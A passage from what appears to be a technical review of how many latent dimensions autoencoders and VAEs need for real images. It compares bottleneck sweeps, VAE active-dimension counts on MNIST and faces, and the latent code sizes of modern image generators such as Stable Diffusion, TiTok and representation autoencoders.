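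The two papers also define an optimum differently. Koehler and colleagues count any sequence of solutions as optimal if its loss falls towards minus infinity, however slowly. By that standard, a VAE with too many active dimensions can still be optimal, because (D − r) log γ has no lower limit for any r below D. Zheng and colleagues compare solutions at the same γ, where each extra dimension raises the loss by ½ log(1/γ).

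During training, γ can differ between solutions. Take a two-dimensional surface in 16 dimensions, and ignore the constants in the loss. A VAE with two active dimensions and γ = 0.0001 has about the same loss as one with three active dimensions and γ = 0.00005. If an extra coordinate helps the network halve its error, removing it would barely change the loss, so training may keep it. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing networks complex enough to reconstruct the data perfectly with d coordinates, so an extra one can't improve the reconstruction.

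The incentive to remove a coordinate weakens relative to the rest of the loss as images get larger. For a 224 × 224 colour image at γ = 0.0001, a superfluous dimension adds 4.6 nats to the loss, and reducing γ by 0.006% lowers the loss by the same amount. An extra coordinate that reduces γ by more than this therefore lowers the total loss, whether it describes a real dimension of the images or only makes up for a shortcoming of the network.

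## How many latent dimensions autoencoders and VAEs use on real images

Researchers can check a count of latent coordinates against a known answer only when the data is artificial. For real images, they look for the point beyond which extra coordinates stop helping. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, estimates from different versions of this search range from 4 to 70 dimensions, with the VAE counts between 8 and 18. The few figures for faces and colour photographs are higher and less settled.

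### The bottleneck sweep

In a bottleneck sweep, researchers train the same autoencoder several times, with a larger latent dimension κ each time, and plot the reconstruction error on images left out of training. If the images lay exactly on a flat d-dimensional surface, the error would fall until κ reached d and then stay at zero. If the surface were curved, the error might not level off until κ reached 2d + 1, and noise in the images would keep it from falling below the noise level.

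A curve that flattens is weak evidence of such a bend. The Gaussian data from the previous section fill all 150,528 dimensions, with variance 1/i² along the i-th principal direction. The best linear autoencoder leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained at κ = 10, 3% at κ = 20 and 0.6% at κ = 100. Each doubling of κ roughly halves the error, so the curve is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes, although on ordinary axes it seems to bend somewhere around 10 or 20. A real bend should still appear on logarithmic axes.

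In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov trained deep autoencoders that compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to 30 numbers and reconstructed them far more accurately than PCA did with 30 components. This work helped popularize nonlinear codes. But Hinton and Salakhutdinov chose the code size themselves, so the result shows only that 30 numbers are enough for a good likeness of a digit.

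### Autoencoders that shrink their own codes

Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (2020), in *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*, let training reduce the dimension of the codes. They start with an autoencoder with a large code dimension κ and add several linear layers, each a κ × κ matrix, between the encoder and the decoder. The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so the added layers don't let the network compute anything new. But gradient descent on a product of matrices tends to find low-rank solutions, in which the codes vary along only a few directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values of the codes' covariance matrix.

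Sun, Thilak and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks*, analysed why this happens. With N linear layers, the update to a direction with singular value σ is proportional to

$$N\,\sigma^{2(N-1)/N}.$$

Given the same error signal, a direction a tenth as strong as another grows 10 times more slowly with two layers and 56 times more slowly with eight. The strongest direction grows until the decoder reproduces that feature of the images, and then the next one starts to grow. Sun and colleagues suspect that training stops adding directions once only rare features remain. If so, the rank leaves out real but uncommon kinds of variation.

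Jing and colleagues first tested the method on 32 × 32 colour images of a square or circle with random colour, size and position. They count seven factors: three for colour, two for position, and one each for size and shape. Strictly, a choice between two shapes adds no dimension, so the images form two separate six-dimensional families. With κ = 32 and two extra layers, the rank came close to seven and reconstructions of held-out images were still excellent. Standard penalties on the size of the codes left many more directions in use.

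On MNIST, with κ = 128, the rank depended heavily on the settings. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using the features of a trained network, and a lower FID is better.

| Extra linear layers | Initial variance of their weights | Rank of the codes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | standard | 70 | 44.0 |
| 4 | standard | 39 | 30.1 |
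| 8 | standard | 8 | 37.4 |
| 12 | standard | 4 | 62.6 |
| 8 | doubled | 43 | 33.8 |
| 8 | quadrupled | 66 | 49.0 |

The network with eight layers and standard weights gave a rank of 8, which is close to some nearest-neighbour estimates for MNIST. But the network that generated the best digits had a rank of 39. Jing and colleagues treat the number of layers as a setting to tune, so the rank isn't an independent measurement of the digits' dimension.

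They also varied κ for 64 × 64 pixel CelebA celebrity faces. The FID of an ordinary autoencoder was 78.2 at κ = 32, 60.1 at 64, 46.0 at 128, 45.4 at 256 and 53.9 at 512. Generating good faces took more than 64 coordinates, although Pope and colleagues estimated that the dataset has at most 26 dimensions. These two figures don't strictly conflict, because FID also depends on how well a simple distribution fits the codes, and extra coordinates may make it easier to fit one.

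The best rank can also depend on the task. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Sun and colleagues found that classification worked best with codes of rank 20 to 35, while image generation worked best at the full rank of 128, the largest they allowed. They leave open whether any single rank is best for a set of images.

### Active dimensions on handwritten digits

VAE training favors leaving latent coordinates unused, because each active one adds to the penalty on codes. After their theorem and synthetic tests, Zheng and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

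| Latent dimension κ | MNIST: active | MNIST: error | Fashion-MNIST: active | Fashion-MNIST: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 14.9 | 5 | 13.2 |
| 16 | 12 | 9.7 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 32 | 13 | 7.5 | 9 | 7.8 |

The number of active dimensions levels off when κ doubles from 16 to 32, as the theorem predicts for data on a manifold. The Gaussian data above would not produce this plateau if the decoder variance γ were free to decrease. The plateau is among the better evidence from VAEs that natural images have low intrinsic dimension.

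However, the reconstruction error still falls, by 23% on MNIST, where the VAE has one more active dimension, and by 13% on Fashion-MNIST, where the number of active dimensions stays the same. If nine coordinates described the clothing completely, having 23 spare coordinates instead of seven should make no difference. The larger VAE may simply have trained better, or some of the coordinates classed as inactive may carry a little information. In either case, the error is far from the zero that the theorem assumes.

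VAE encoders usually add independent noise to each latent coordinate. When Zheng and colleagues allowed the noise in different coordinates to be correlated, the number of active dimensions on MNIST fell further, from 13 to 8, and the error fell from 7.6 to 4.5. They think correlated noise helps training avoid poor solutions. The standard VAE therefore used more dimensions than a VAE needs for that level of accuracy.

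Holden, Pereyra and Zygalakis (2021), in *Bayesian Imaging with Data-Driven Priors Encoded by Neural Networks*, used a VAE trained on MNIST to help restore noisy, blurred and incomplete digits. To choose the number of latent dimensions, they trained VAEs of different sizes and added up the variances of the encoder's mean codes across the test images. A fully used coordinate adds about one to this total, while an unused one adds almost nothing because its mean hardly changes. Above 12 dimensions, the total fell below the number of dimensions and the loss on held-out digits stopped improving noticeably, so they chose 12. The agreement between the two measures supports that choice, but they assumed the manifold hypothesis and sought a practical setting rather than a test of it.

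### Letting the count vary from image to image

An ordinary VAE tends to use the same coordinates for every image. Inactive coordinates contain only noise, and the decoder's simplest way to keep that noise out of the image is to give those coordinates zero weight, which makes them unusable for all images. If the digit 1 needs fewer coordinates than the digit 8, the VAE can't easily use fewer for it.

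To remove this obstacle, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed one step in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. Their model, VAEase, multiplies each coordinate of the noisy code by one minus its encoder standard deviation before passing it to the decoder. Inactive coordinates have a standard deviation near one, so they become nearly zero, while active ones hardly change. The decoder can then keep a weight for every coordinate. Lu and colleagues prove that, for data on a union of manifolds, the number of active dimensions an optimal VAEase uses at each point equals the dimension of that point's manifold, provided κ is at least the sum of the manifolds' dimensions.

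On artificial data from three flat four-dimensional subspaces, VAEase found 5, 4 and 4 dimensions. An ordinary VAE found 13 for each, close to the subspaces' combined total of 12. On four curved surfaces with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, VAEase found 5, 5, 11 and 11, while the VAE found between 17 and 21.

On MNIST, VAEase used 16.2 active dimensions on average, compared with 18.0 for the ordinary VAE at nearly the same error. On Fashion-MNIST it used 12.4, compared with 18.1. If each class of image lay on its own manifold, one might expect different classes to use different coordinates. In MNIST, the sets of active coordinates for two images differed by only 0.49 coordinates on average when the digits were different, and by 0.31 when they were the same. In Fashion-MNIST, they differed by 2.11 for different types of clothing and 0.68 for the same type, which fits the union of manifolds hypothesis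 better.

Lu and colleagues also tested VAEase on images whose dimension has a known upper limit. They trained a GAN on MNIST with codes of 16 numbers, so its digits have at most 16 dimensions. VAEase estimated 14.9, while two methods based on diffusion models gave figures above 100. Because the generated digits look like real ones, they suggest 16 or slightly fewer as a reasonable figure for MNIST itself. The test is a good check of VAEase but weaker evidence about MNIST, since a GAN can produce convincing digits while leaving out many small variations in real handwriting.

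### Why the figures for MNIST differ

| Study | Model | κ | Dimensions on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | Autoencoder with 2 to 12 extra linear layers | 128 | 4 to 70 |
| Zheng and colleagues | VAE, correlated encoder noise | 32 | 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | VAE, also given each digit's label | 32 | 12 |
| Zheng and colleagues | VAE | 32 | 13 |
| Holden and colleagues | VAE | varied | 12 |
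| Lu and colleagues | VAEase | 32 | 16.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | VAE | 32 | 18.0 |

The methods count different things. The rank of the codes is the number of linear directions they span, which can exceed the dimension of the surface they lie on if that surface is curved. The VAE counts depend on a cutoff for the encoder variances, which Lu and colleagues set where it best separated the variances into two groups.

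The count also depends on the network and its training. The two ordinary VAEs with κ = 32 differ by five dimensions on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, one has 9 active dimensions and the other 18.1, with similar reported errors. So the choice of architecture, training schedule and cutoff can double the count for the same images and kind of model.

The number of latent dimensions a model uses also means little without its error. Lu and colleagues say that near-zero error is unrealistic on real images, so they compare how many dimensions different models need to reach roughly the same error. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it gives the number of dimensions needed for one level of accuracy, whereas the intrinsic dimension is the number at which the error reaches the noise level and stops falling.

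The VAE counts of 12 and 13 match the highest nearest-neighbour estimates for MNIST, which run from 7 to 13 with the MLE. Given the range in the table, this could easily be a coincidence. Across the VAEs, a recognisable digit takes between about 8 and 20 numbers, compared with the image's 784 pixels.

### Faces, colour photographs and drawings

*Fondue* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2022) introduces a fast algorithm for choosing κ. The algorithm, FONDUE, trains VAEs for only a few passes through the data, then uses a nearest-neighbour estimator to measure the intrinsic dimension of both the encoder's mean codes and the noisy codes sampled around them. An unused coordinate is nearly constant in the mean codes but pure noise in the sampled ones, so the two estimates diverge once κ exceeds the number of coordinates the VAE uses. FONDUE returns the largest κ at which the gap is still small relative to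 the estimate for the images.

| Images | Stated factors | MLE from pixels | FONDUE, convolutional VAE | FONDUE, fully connected VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric solids | 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 5 | 11 | 12.2 | 6.6 |
| CelebA (faces) | unknown | 22 | 50.2 | 39 |

The fully connected VAE's figure for dSprites is reasonable. A smooth code needs two numbers for orientation, because a full turn returns to the start, so six or seven coordinates would be natural. The convolutional VAE used nearly twice as many on the same images, so its figure of 50 for faces could also be too high. But 50 coordinates didn't capture everything, since the reconstructions of faces still improved slightly as the VAE added more coordinates, which it used for only some faces.

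In *Understanding Variational Autoencoders with Intrinsic Dimension and Information Imbalance*, Camboulin, Doimo and Glielmo (2024) trained convolutional VAEs on CIFAR-10, with the number of latent dimensions, κ, ranging from 2 to 128. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer with TwoNN, a method based on two nearest neighbours. In every VAE, the estimate rose and then fell through the encoder. When κ was about 32 or more, it also rose and then fell through the decoder. They conclude that a VAE behaves differently once κ exceeds the intrinsic dimension of the data.

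Camboulin and colleagues also measured the change by checking whether images that are neighbours in one layer are neighbours in the input. The codes preserved the input's neighbours increasingly well up to κ = 16, then less well at larger sizes. They suggest that larger codes contain more abstract features. A simpler explanation may be that the measurements used noisy codes, in which case unused coordinates would add random amounts to every distance and scramble the neighbours.

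The match with the data's dimension is loose. Camboulin and colleagues estimate the dimension of the input images at around 20 in one place and around 30 in another, while Pope and colleagues got 11 with the same type of estimator. Camboulin and colleagues' estimate also rose to about 80 inside the encoder, where the true dimension can't rise. The change does show that these VAEs start using a larger κ differently somewhere between 16 and 32.

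A different approach measures how much each direction in the code changes the image. Let J be the matrix of the decoder's derivatives at some code, with one column per latent coordinate. The κ × κ matrix

$$g = J^{\mathsf T} J$$

is the decoder's pullback metric, which gives the distance the image moves for any small change in the code. Each direction that leaves the image unchanged gives g an eigenvalue of zero, so the number of nonzero eigenvalues is the dimension of the decoder's output at that point. Two coordinates that change the image in the same way count only once, which avoids the double counting that Koehler and colleagues observed in linear VAEs.

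Causin and Marta (2025), in *Estimating Dataset Dimension via Singular Metrics under the Manifold Hypothesis*, used this method but computed an equivalent matrix from the encoder. They tested it on 128 × 128 drawings of two discs and a line, for which they list 12 factors. In a VAE with κ = 25, the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the twelfth. On 500 of the drawings, the MLE gave 13, the correlation dimension 8 and local PCA 29. For simulated X-ray projections of the same drawings, the VAE method gave 11. The 12 listed factors include the line's colour, but the line is described as white. If its colour never varies, the correct dimension is 11 and the VAE's estimate for the drawings is one too high.

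### Low-dimensional output is built in

A decoder's output has at most κ dimensions, whatever data the decoder was trained on. We can measure the output's dimension using neighbours, singular values or the pullback metric, but we can't draw conclusions about photographs from the result unless we know how closely the output matches them.

A code of 12 numbers would reconstruct television static very poorly. If 784 pixels vary independently and equally, the best linear code of that size removes only 12/784, or 1.5%, of the squared error. Autoencoders do far better on digits, which is evidence that the digits have structure, and that evidence comes entirely from the reconstruction error.

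Smooth transitions between images are limited evidence that a model captures the variety in its data. Jing and colleagues encoded two held-out digits and decoded points along the straight line between their codes. Their model produced cleaner intermediate digits than an ordinary autoencoder. But any continuous decoder turns a continuous path of codes into a continuous series of images. If the intermediate images look real, the decoder has learned a well-organised family of images, but that family may still leave out most of the data. For example, a model that generates only upright 3s could have perfect transitions.

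A smooth transition can even pass through images that don't belong to the data. In the dataset of squares and circles, every path from a square to a circle does this, because the dataset contains no shapes in between.

### A curve through every training image

Dai and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible VAE can fit a single curve through its whole training set, so low error on the training images does not by itself show how many dimensions the images need. Lu and colleagues see this as a practical danger, because an ordinary VAE needs a more complex decoder for its active coordinates to vary between images, and that complexity makes it easier to memorise the training set.

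Testing on held-out images reveals such a curve. It passes through the training images, but nothing makes it pass near a new one, so the error on a new image would be about as large as its distance from the most similar training image. The decoder would also be extremely steep. Nearly all standard Gaussian codes lie between −3 and 3, so a curve through MNIST's 60,000 training digits would have to pass through about 10,000 digits per unit of code.

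Less extreme folding is harder to detect. Suppose the images have dimension d and an overall size of about one, and the decoder has to come within a distance ε of all of them. Patches of size ε divide the images into about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parts. A decoder with κ coordinates and Lipschitz constant L, its greatest steepness, can reach about $(L/\varepsilon)^{\kappa}$ such patches. Ignoring constant factors, it therefore needs

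$$L \ge \varepsilon^{\,1-d/\kappa}.$$

With 12 coordinates and 24-dimensional images, the decoder's steepness L must be at least 10 for an error of a tenth of the images' size, and at least 100 for an error of a hundredth. A steepness of 10 is modest, so a 12-coordinate autoencoder with an error of a tenth doesn't rule out 24-dimensional images, even if the error is on held-out images. A decoder that has to become steeper as the error falls would suggest that the images have more dimensions than the autoencoder has coordinates. None of the MNIST studies above reports this.

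### What squared error and the code penalty leave out

Squared error gives little weight to fine texture. Suppose the values in a set of photographs have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, and fine texture such as grass or woven cloth contributes a standard deviation of 3. Texture then accounts for 9/2,500, or 0.36%, of the variance, so an autoencoder could lose all of it and still explain 99.6%. Yet that texture, spread over 150,528 values, could add thousands of dimensions. When a code has no room for such detail, the output with the lowest expected error is an average over the possibilities, which looks blurry.

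In a VAE, the penalty on codes removes further variation. Some models multiply this penalty by a weight β, which, for a fixed decoder variance γ, has the same effect on the solution as multiplying γ by β. In the Gaussian example with γ = 0.01, the best linear VAE keeps about 10 directions at β = 1 but only two at β = 20 on the same data.

Too strong a penalty can cause posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives most or all coordinates the same standard Gaussian distribution for every image, so the codes carry almost no information about the image. Bonheme and Grzes deliberately caused collapse by training VAEs with 10 coordinates on dSprites at β = 20. Most coordinates became inactive and the reconstructions were poor. Because useful pruning also makes coordinates inactive, distinguishing it from collapse requires checking the reconstruction error as well as the count. The error stays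 low if the VAE has dropped only unnecessary coordinates.

Causin and Marta saw a similar effect on a curved surface in three dimensions. At β = 0.1, their VAE reproduced the surface, and the eigenvalues showed a clear gap after the second. At β = 10, it learned only a small region around the lowest point, and the gap disappeared.

### What a convincing result would look like

The strongest result would be a sweep in which the held-out error falls to the level of the camera's noise at some κ and stays there as κ grows. An error that low would mean that the code had captured the texture along with everything else. The noise could be measured separately by photographing each scene twice. The decoder's steepness should stay about the same as the error falls, and the error should level off at the same κ regardless of the architecture, the cutoff or the number of training images.

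The same networks should also show no bend on data that have none. A good control would be artificial images with the same power spectrum as the photographs but otherwise random, like the noise that Chandler and Field compared with natural patches. If an autoencoder showed a bend at 30 for both sets of images, the bend would reflect the spectrum or the network. The same test should also give the correct dimension for images whose dimension is known.

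The studies that come closest each meet part of this standard. Jing and colleagues used shapes with known factors, Causin and Marta used drawings with known factors, and VAEase passed a test with a known upper limit, but all these images are artificial. On real digits, Zheng and colleagues found that the number of active dimensions levelled off while the error was still falling. Holden and colleagues also found a plateau in the held-out loss, for a single architecture.

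The evidence for colour photographs and faces is further from the standard. Reconstructions of CelebA faces were still improving after 50 coordinates, and CIFAR-10 images came out best at a rank of 128, the highest that Sun and colleagues tried. The dimension could still be low, since 50 and 128 are both far below the number of pixel values, but neither experiment reached the point where adding dimensions stopped improving the images, which would have revealed a low dimension.

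## Latent sizes in the autoencoders of current image generators

Current image generators use autoencoders with thousands of latent coordinates, far more than the 128 at which the CIFAR-10 experiment stopped. The autoencoder in the original Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image system, turns a 512 × 512 colour image, which has 786,432 values, into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position. The grid has 16,384 numbers in total, 48 times fewer than the image but hundreds of times more than the 26 to 43 dimensions that nearest-neighbour methods estimated for ImageNet.

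### Compressing first, generating second

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) describe the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first train an autoencoder, then freeze it, encode the training images, and train a diffusion model on the codes. To make a new image, the diffusion model generates a code, and the decoder turns that code into pixels in one pass.

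The split saves computation. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people can barely see, and a diffusion model that works on pixels has to process all of them at every step. The autoencoder removes much of this detail once, so the diffusion model mainly processes what the image shows.

These autoencoders differ from the VAEs of the previous sections in two ways. First, their training adds a perceptual loss, which compares features that another network computes from the original image and its reconstruction, and a discriminator that penalises unrealistic patches. Both keep the output sharp, but they also reward a decoder for inventing believable texture. Second, the VAE penalty on codes is so weak that it would switch off only coordinates that hardly affect the image, so the length of the code is essentially the designer's choice.

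### A sweep without a bend

The designer chooses the downsampling factor, which is the image's width divided by the latent grid's width, and the number of channels, which is how many numbers are stored at each grid position. Rombach and colleagues trained autoencoders with many combinations of the two on one photograph collection and tested them on ImageNet images, which amounts to a bottleneck sweep on large colour photographs. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures pixel accuracy in decibels (dB) and rises by about 3 dB when the squared error halves. The code sizes below are for a 256 × 256 image.

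| Downsampling factor | Channels | Numbers in the code | PSNR (dB) | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 1,024 | 20.4 | 7.30 |
| 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 21.9 | 2.63 |
| 32 | 64 | 4,096 | 22.3 | 2.04 |
| 16 | 16 | 4,096 | 24.1 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4,096 | 24.2 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 12,288 | 27.5 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 32,768 | 32.5 | 0.09 |

With the best result at each code size, every doubling of the code cuts the squared error by roughly 30 to 55%, and the cuts don't get smaller as the code grows. The full-dimensional Gaussian data used earlier behave much the same way. If photographs had a few dozen dimensions and these networks could exploit that, the accuracy should have levelled off long before the code reached 1,024 numbers.

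This isn't evidence that photographs have tens of thousands of dimensions, because the networks were not trained for squared error alone and they divide their codes evenly over the image, which may be very inefficient. But even the largest code leaves a typical error of about 6 grey levels out of 255, and the 4,096-number code leaves about 16. The error never fell to the level of camera noise, so the sweep cannot show where it would stop falling.

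Rombach and colleagues also trained generators on codes of different sizes with the same computing budget. On ImageNet, downsampling by a factor of 8 gave an FID 38 points better than training directly on pixels after two million steps. With a factor of 32, image quality soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had already lost too much information. Factors of 4 to 16 gave the best balance, and ImageNet needed milder compression than faces did.

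That balance changes with the size of the generator. For the third version of Stable Diffusion, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, kept the factor of 8 but compared 4, 8 and 16 channels. The PSNR rose from 25.1 to 26.4 and then 28.6 dB, and the reconstruction FID fell from 2.41 to 1.06. They expected larger codes to be harder to generate, and found that the 16-channel version gained more as the generator grew. They chose 16 channels, which encode a 512 × 512 image in 65,536 numbers, only a 12-fold reduction. The code could be four times as long as before because the generators had become large enough to handle it, so the increase does not reflect a change in the complexity of photographs.

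### Counting bits instead of coordinates

Other researchers have made much shorter codes. *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (Yu, Weber and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiTok, a tokeniser, which is an autoencoder whose code is a list of tokens. TiTok describes a 256 × 256 image with 32 tokens, each chosen from a learned codebook of 4,096 entries. Each token takes 12 bits, so the whole code takes 384 bits, or 48 bytes, compared with about 1.6 million bits for the raw pixels.

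The 32 tokens are not 32 dimensions. There are about 4 × 10^115 possible codes, and a decoder that adds no randomness can produce at most one image from each, so its possible outputs form a finite set, which has dimension zero. The number of bits doesn't determine a number of coordinates either, because the same 384 bits could record 48 coordinates at 8 bits each or 384 coordinates at one bit each.

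The dimension is the number of bits that an ideal code adds for each halving of the error. Rombach and colleagues trained some autoencoders with codebooks, which allows a crude estimate of this number. One uses 14,336 bits for a 256 × 256 image and reaches 23.1 dB, and another uses 53,248 bits and reaches 27.4 dB. The second has about 0.7 halvings less error, so the rate is around 54,000 bits per halving, which taken literally would be the dimension. That figure is probably much too high, because these codes are far from ideal, since they use as many bits for a patch of clear sky as for a face. Still, it shows how far practical codes are from demonstrating a dimension of 43.

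The number of tokens needed also depends on the size of the network. In early tests by Yu and colleagues, a small tokeniser with 128 tokens, a medium one with 64 and a large one with 32 reconstructed images about equally well. The large one had about 14 times as many parameters as the small one. A larger decoder can store more information about what photographs usually look like, so the code has to specify less.

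### Faithful copies and plausible substitutes

TiTok's reconstruction FID of 2.21 is slightly better than the 2.28 of an earlier tokeniser that used 256 tokens and 2,560 bits. But FID measures how similar two collections of images are, not how closely each reconstruction matches its original, so a decoder that replaced every dog with a different, equally convincing dog could still have an excellent FID.

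A test by Yu and colleagues shows how much the decoder contributes. They froze the encoder and the codebook, so that every image kept the same 384 bits, and trained only the decoder further. The FID fell from 5.48 to 2.21. Since the code for each image did not change, the gain came from the decoder using the code better and filling in more realistically the details the code leaves out.

In *FlexTok*, Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues (2025) took this further with codes of 1 to 256 tokens. Each token has one of 64,000 values, or about 16 bits. During training they randomly removed tokens from the end of the list, which forced the most important content into the first ones. Their decoder is a generative model that starts from random noise and uses the tokens as instructions, much as a text-to-image model uses a caption.

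Even a single token gave plausible images. Closeness to the original, measured in pixels and by a model of human similarity judgements, improved steadily with more tokens. Larger FlexTok networks had much better FIDs but gained less on these measures of closeness, as one would expect if a stronger decoder mostly fills in missing detail more plausibly. Bachmann and colleagues also decoded the same generated tokens with ten different random seeds. For the prompt "a red apple", the images soon became similar as tokens were added, and 4 to 16 tokens were enough. A detailed prompt about graffiti of a rocket ship needed all 256, and with fewer tokens the images varied much more.

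With this kind of decoder, the code doesn't limit the dimension of the output. FlexTok's decoder starts from noise with 16,384 numbers for a 256 × 256 image, and it can turn that noise into texture, background or clothing that the tokens don't specify. A short code therefore shows only how few bits are needed to choose a family of plausible images.

### Codes as large as the image

Representation autoencoders can have latents as large as the image itself. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) took networks already trained to extract useful features from images, kept them frozen as encoders, and trained only a decoder. Their main encoder, DINOv2, turns a 256 × 256 image into 256 tokens, each a list of 768 continuous values rather than a codebook entry. That makes 196,608 numbers in total, the same as the number of pixel values in the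 image.

Even a code this long can give an inaccurate copy. The reconstruction FID was 0.49, better than the 0.62 of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, measured a PSNR of only 18.9 dB for these reconstructions. Rombach and colleagues reached 24.2 dB with 4,096 numbers. The DINOv2 code is 48 times as long, yet its squared error is more than three times as large. DINOv2 was not trained to preserve pixels, and its last layer leaves out much of the fine detail. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports far better reconstructions from a frozen encoder when the decoder also receives features from earlier layers.

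Many researchers had expected diffusion models to fail on such long codes, and at first they did. A standard model had an FID of 23.1 on these codes, compared with 7.1 on Stable Diffusion's. To find out why, Zheng, Ma and colleagues trained generators on a single image. Training succeeded only if the network's internal layers held at least 768 numbers per token, as many as the token itself.

This requirement comes from the noise, not from the dimension of the data, since a single image has dimension zero. The network had to predict the velocity, which is the added noise minus the clean code, and the noise varies in all 768 directions of each token. A network of width w can produce output in only w of a token's n directions, so its average squared error is at least (n − w)/n. This minimum is 0.50 for a width of 384 and tokens of 768 numbers, and the measured loss was 0.52. For a width of 768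 and tokens of 1,024 numbers, the minimum is 0.25, and the measured loss was 0.27.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues also shifted the training towards stronger noise, because when many numbers describe the same content, the noise in them partly averages out and a given noise level hides less. Their formula moves the midpoint of the schedule from 50% noise to about 87%. This change alone reduced the FID from 23.1 to 4.8. Training the decoder on slightly noisy codes then lowered it to 4.3, and adding a short but very wide final stage to the generator lowered it to 2.2.

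So a generator doesn't need a short code. This is compatible with the manifold hypothesis, because long codes can still lie on a low-dimensional set. A Lipschitz encoder cannot raise the dimension of a set of images, so the codes for the five-dimensional family of cup photographs would form a set of at most five dimensions, even with 196,608 numbers in each code.

### Redundancy within the codes

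Feng and colleagues examined how the numbers in such codes vary by applying principal component analysis to 200,000 patch tokens from ImageNet.

| Encoder | Numbers per token | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 99% | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base size | 768 | 507 | 726 | 18.9 |
| Masked autoencoder | 768 | 103 | 578 | 28.1 |
| DINOv2, large size | 1,024 | 672 | 965 | 17.3 |
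| DINOv2, large, tuned for reconstruction | 1,024 | 129 | 726 | 29.1 |

Tuning the large DINOv2 model to reconstruct images made the reconstructions from its codes far more accurate, but it also reduced the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the codes' variance from 672 to 129. The number of high-variance directions therefore does not measure how much information a code contains about an image.

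Feng and colleagues suggest that the tuned codes imitate the low-dimensional surface on which natural images are thought to lie, but this assumes that the surface exists. The codes may simply have inherited a familiar property of pixels, that coarse patterns of light and dark account for most of the variance. It also takes 129 components to explain 90% of the variance and 726 to explain 99%, which looks more like a gradual decline in variance across components than a surface with a definite dimension.

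Their training fix does use the redundancy. They had the generator predict the clean code instead of the velocity, so it no longer had to reproduce noise in directions where the codes barely vary. This improved text-to-image generation with both of the accurate encoders they tried.

### Reconstruction against ease of generation

*KVAE* (2026), which introduces a family of tokenisers, describes the usual dilemma in which, with a fixed budget for training the generator, more channels can improve reconstruction but make generated images worse. The paper adds that nobody has established the exact mechanism. Results that Zheng, Ma and colleagues collected for 256 × 256 ImageNet images suggest that length is only part of the explanation. All the generators in this table are of similar size and trained for 80 passes through the data.

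| What the generator produces | Numbers per image | FID of generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion codes | 4,096 | 7.13 |
| VA-VAE codes | 8,192 | 4.29 |
| DINOv2 codes | 196,608 | 4.28 |
| Pixels | 196,608 | 51.09 |

VA-VAE is a VAE trained to bring its codes closer to the features of a pretrained network. DINOv2's codes are 24 times as long as VA-VAE's but gave the same quality. Generating pixels directly gave much worse results, although the pixels are only as long as DINOv2's codes. Pixel generators have since improved a great deal, and *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 2.22.

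The main argument for shortening these codes is efficiency. Dong, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *RePack then Refine*, found that 32 of the 768 components in the features of DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, hold about 77% of the variance. They trained a linear layer that keeps 32 numbers per token, or 8,192 per image, and reached an FID of 1.82 after 64 passes through the data. A separate network then restored fine detail and lowered the FID to 1.65. As evidence that long codes slow learning, they compare an FID of 2.11 for VA-VAE with 4.28 for the DINOv2 codes. But the first score appears to use guidance, while the second does not. Guidance pushes images more strongly towards the requested category and usually lowers the FID. Without it the two are level, as the table shows.

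*Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) compresses DINOv2's features to 4,096 numbers and reports an FID of 3.34 without guidance. Its generators failed to converge when trained on codes of 24,576 numbers, although Zheng, Ma and colleagues had successfully trained generators on codes eight times as long. A failure at a given code length may therefore be due more to the training method than to the images.

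Recent work looks for other properties that make a code easy to generate. *Image Tokenizers Should Be Trained Between Images* (2026) cites findings by Xu and colleagues that generated codes tend to fall near the lines between neighbouring training codes. The quality of images decoded along those lines predicts generation quality better than reconstruction quality does. *Latent Forcing* (2026) considers the order of generation. In latent diffusion, the generator produces the coarse structure before the decoder adds detail, and a model that generates pixels and codes together can follow a similar order.

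### What the size of a code can bound

The autoencoder with 4,096 latent numbers reproduces a 256 × 256 image with a typical error of about 16 grey levels, so its decoder needs at most 4,096 coordinates for that level of accuracy. The intrinsic dimension of photographs could still be higher, because the remaining error could contain texture that varies in thousands of further ways.

The latent size isn't a lower limit on the intrinsic dimension either, since the numbers in a code depend on each other. If they varied independently, one could draw each at random, decode the result and get a natural image, without needing a diffusion model. Generators may not use all the variation in the codes. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) finds that the codes of real photographs span more dimensions than those of versions regenerated by Stable Diffusion.

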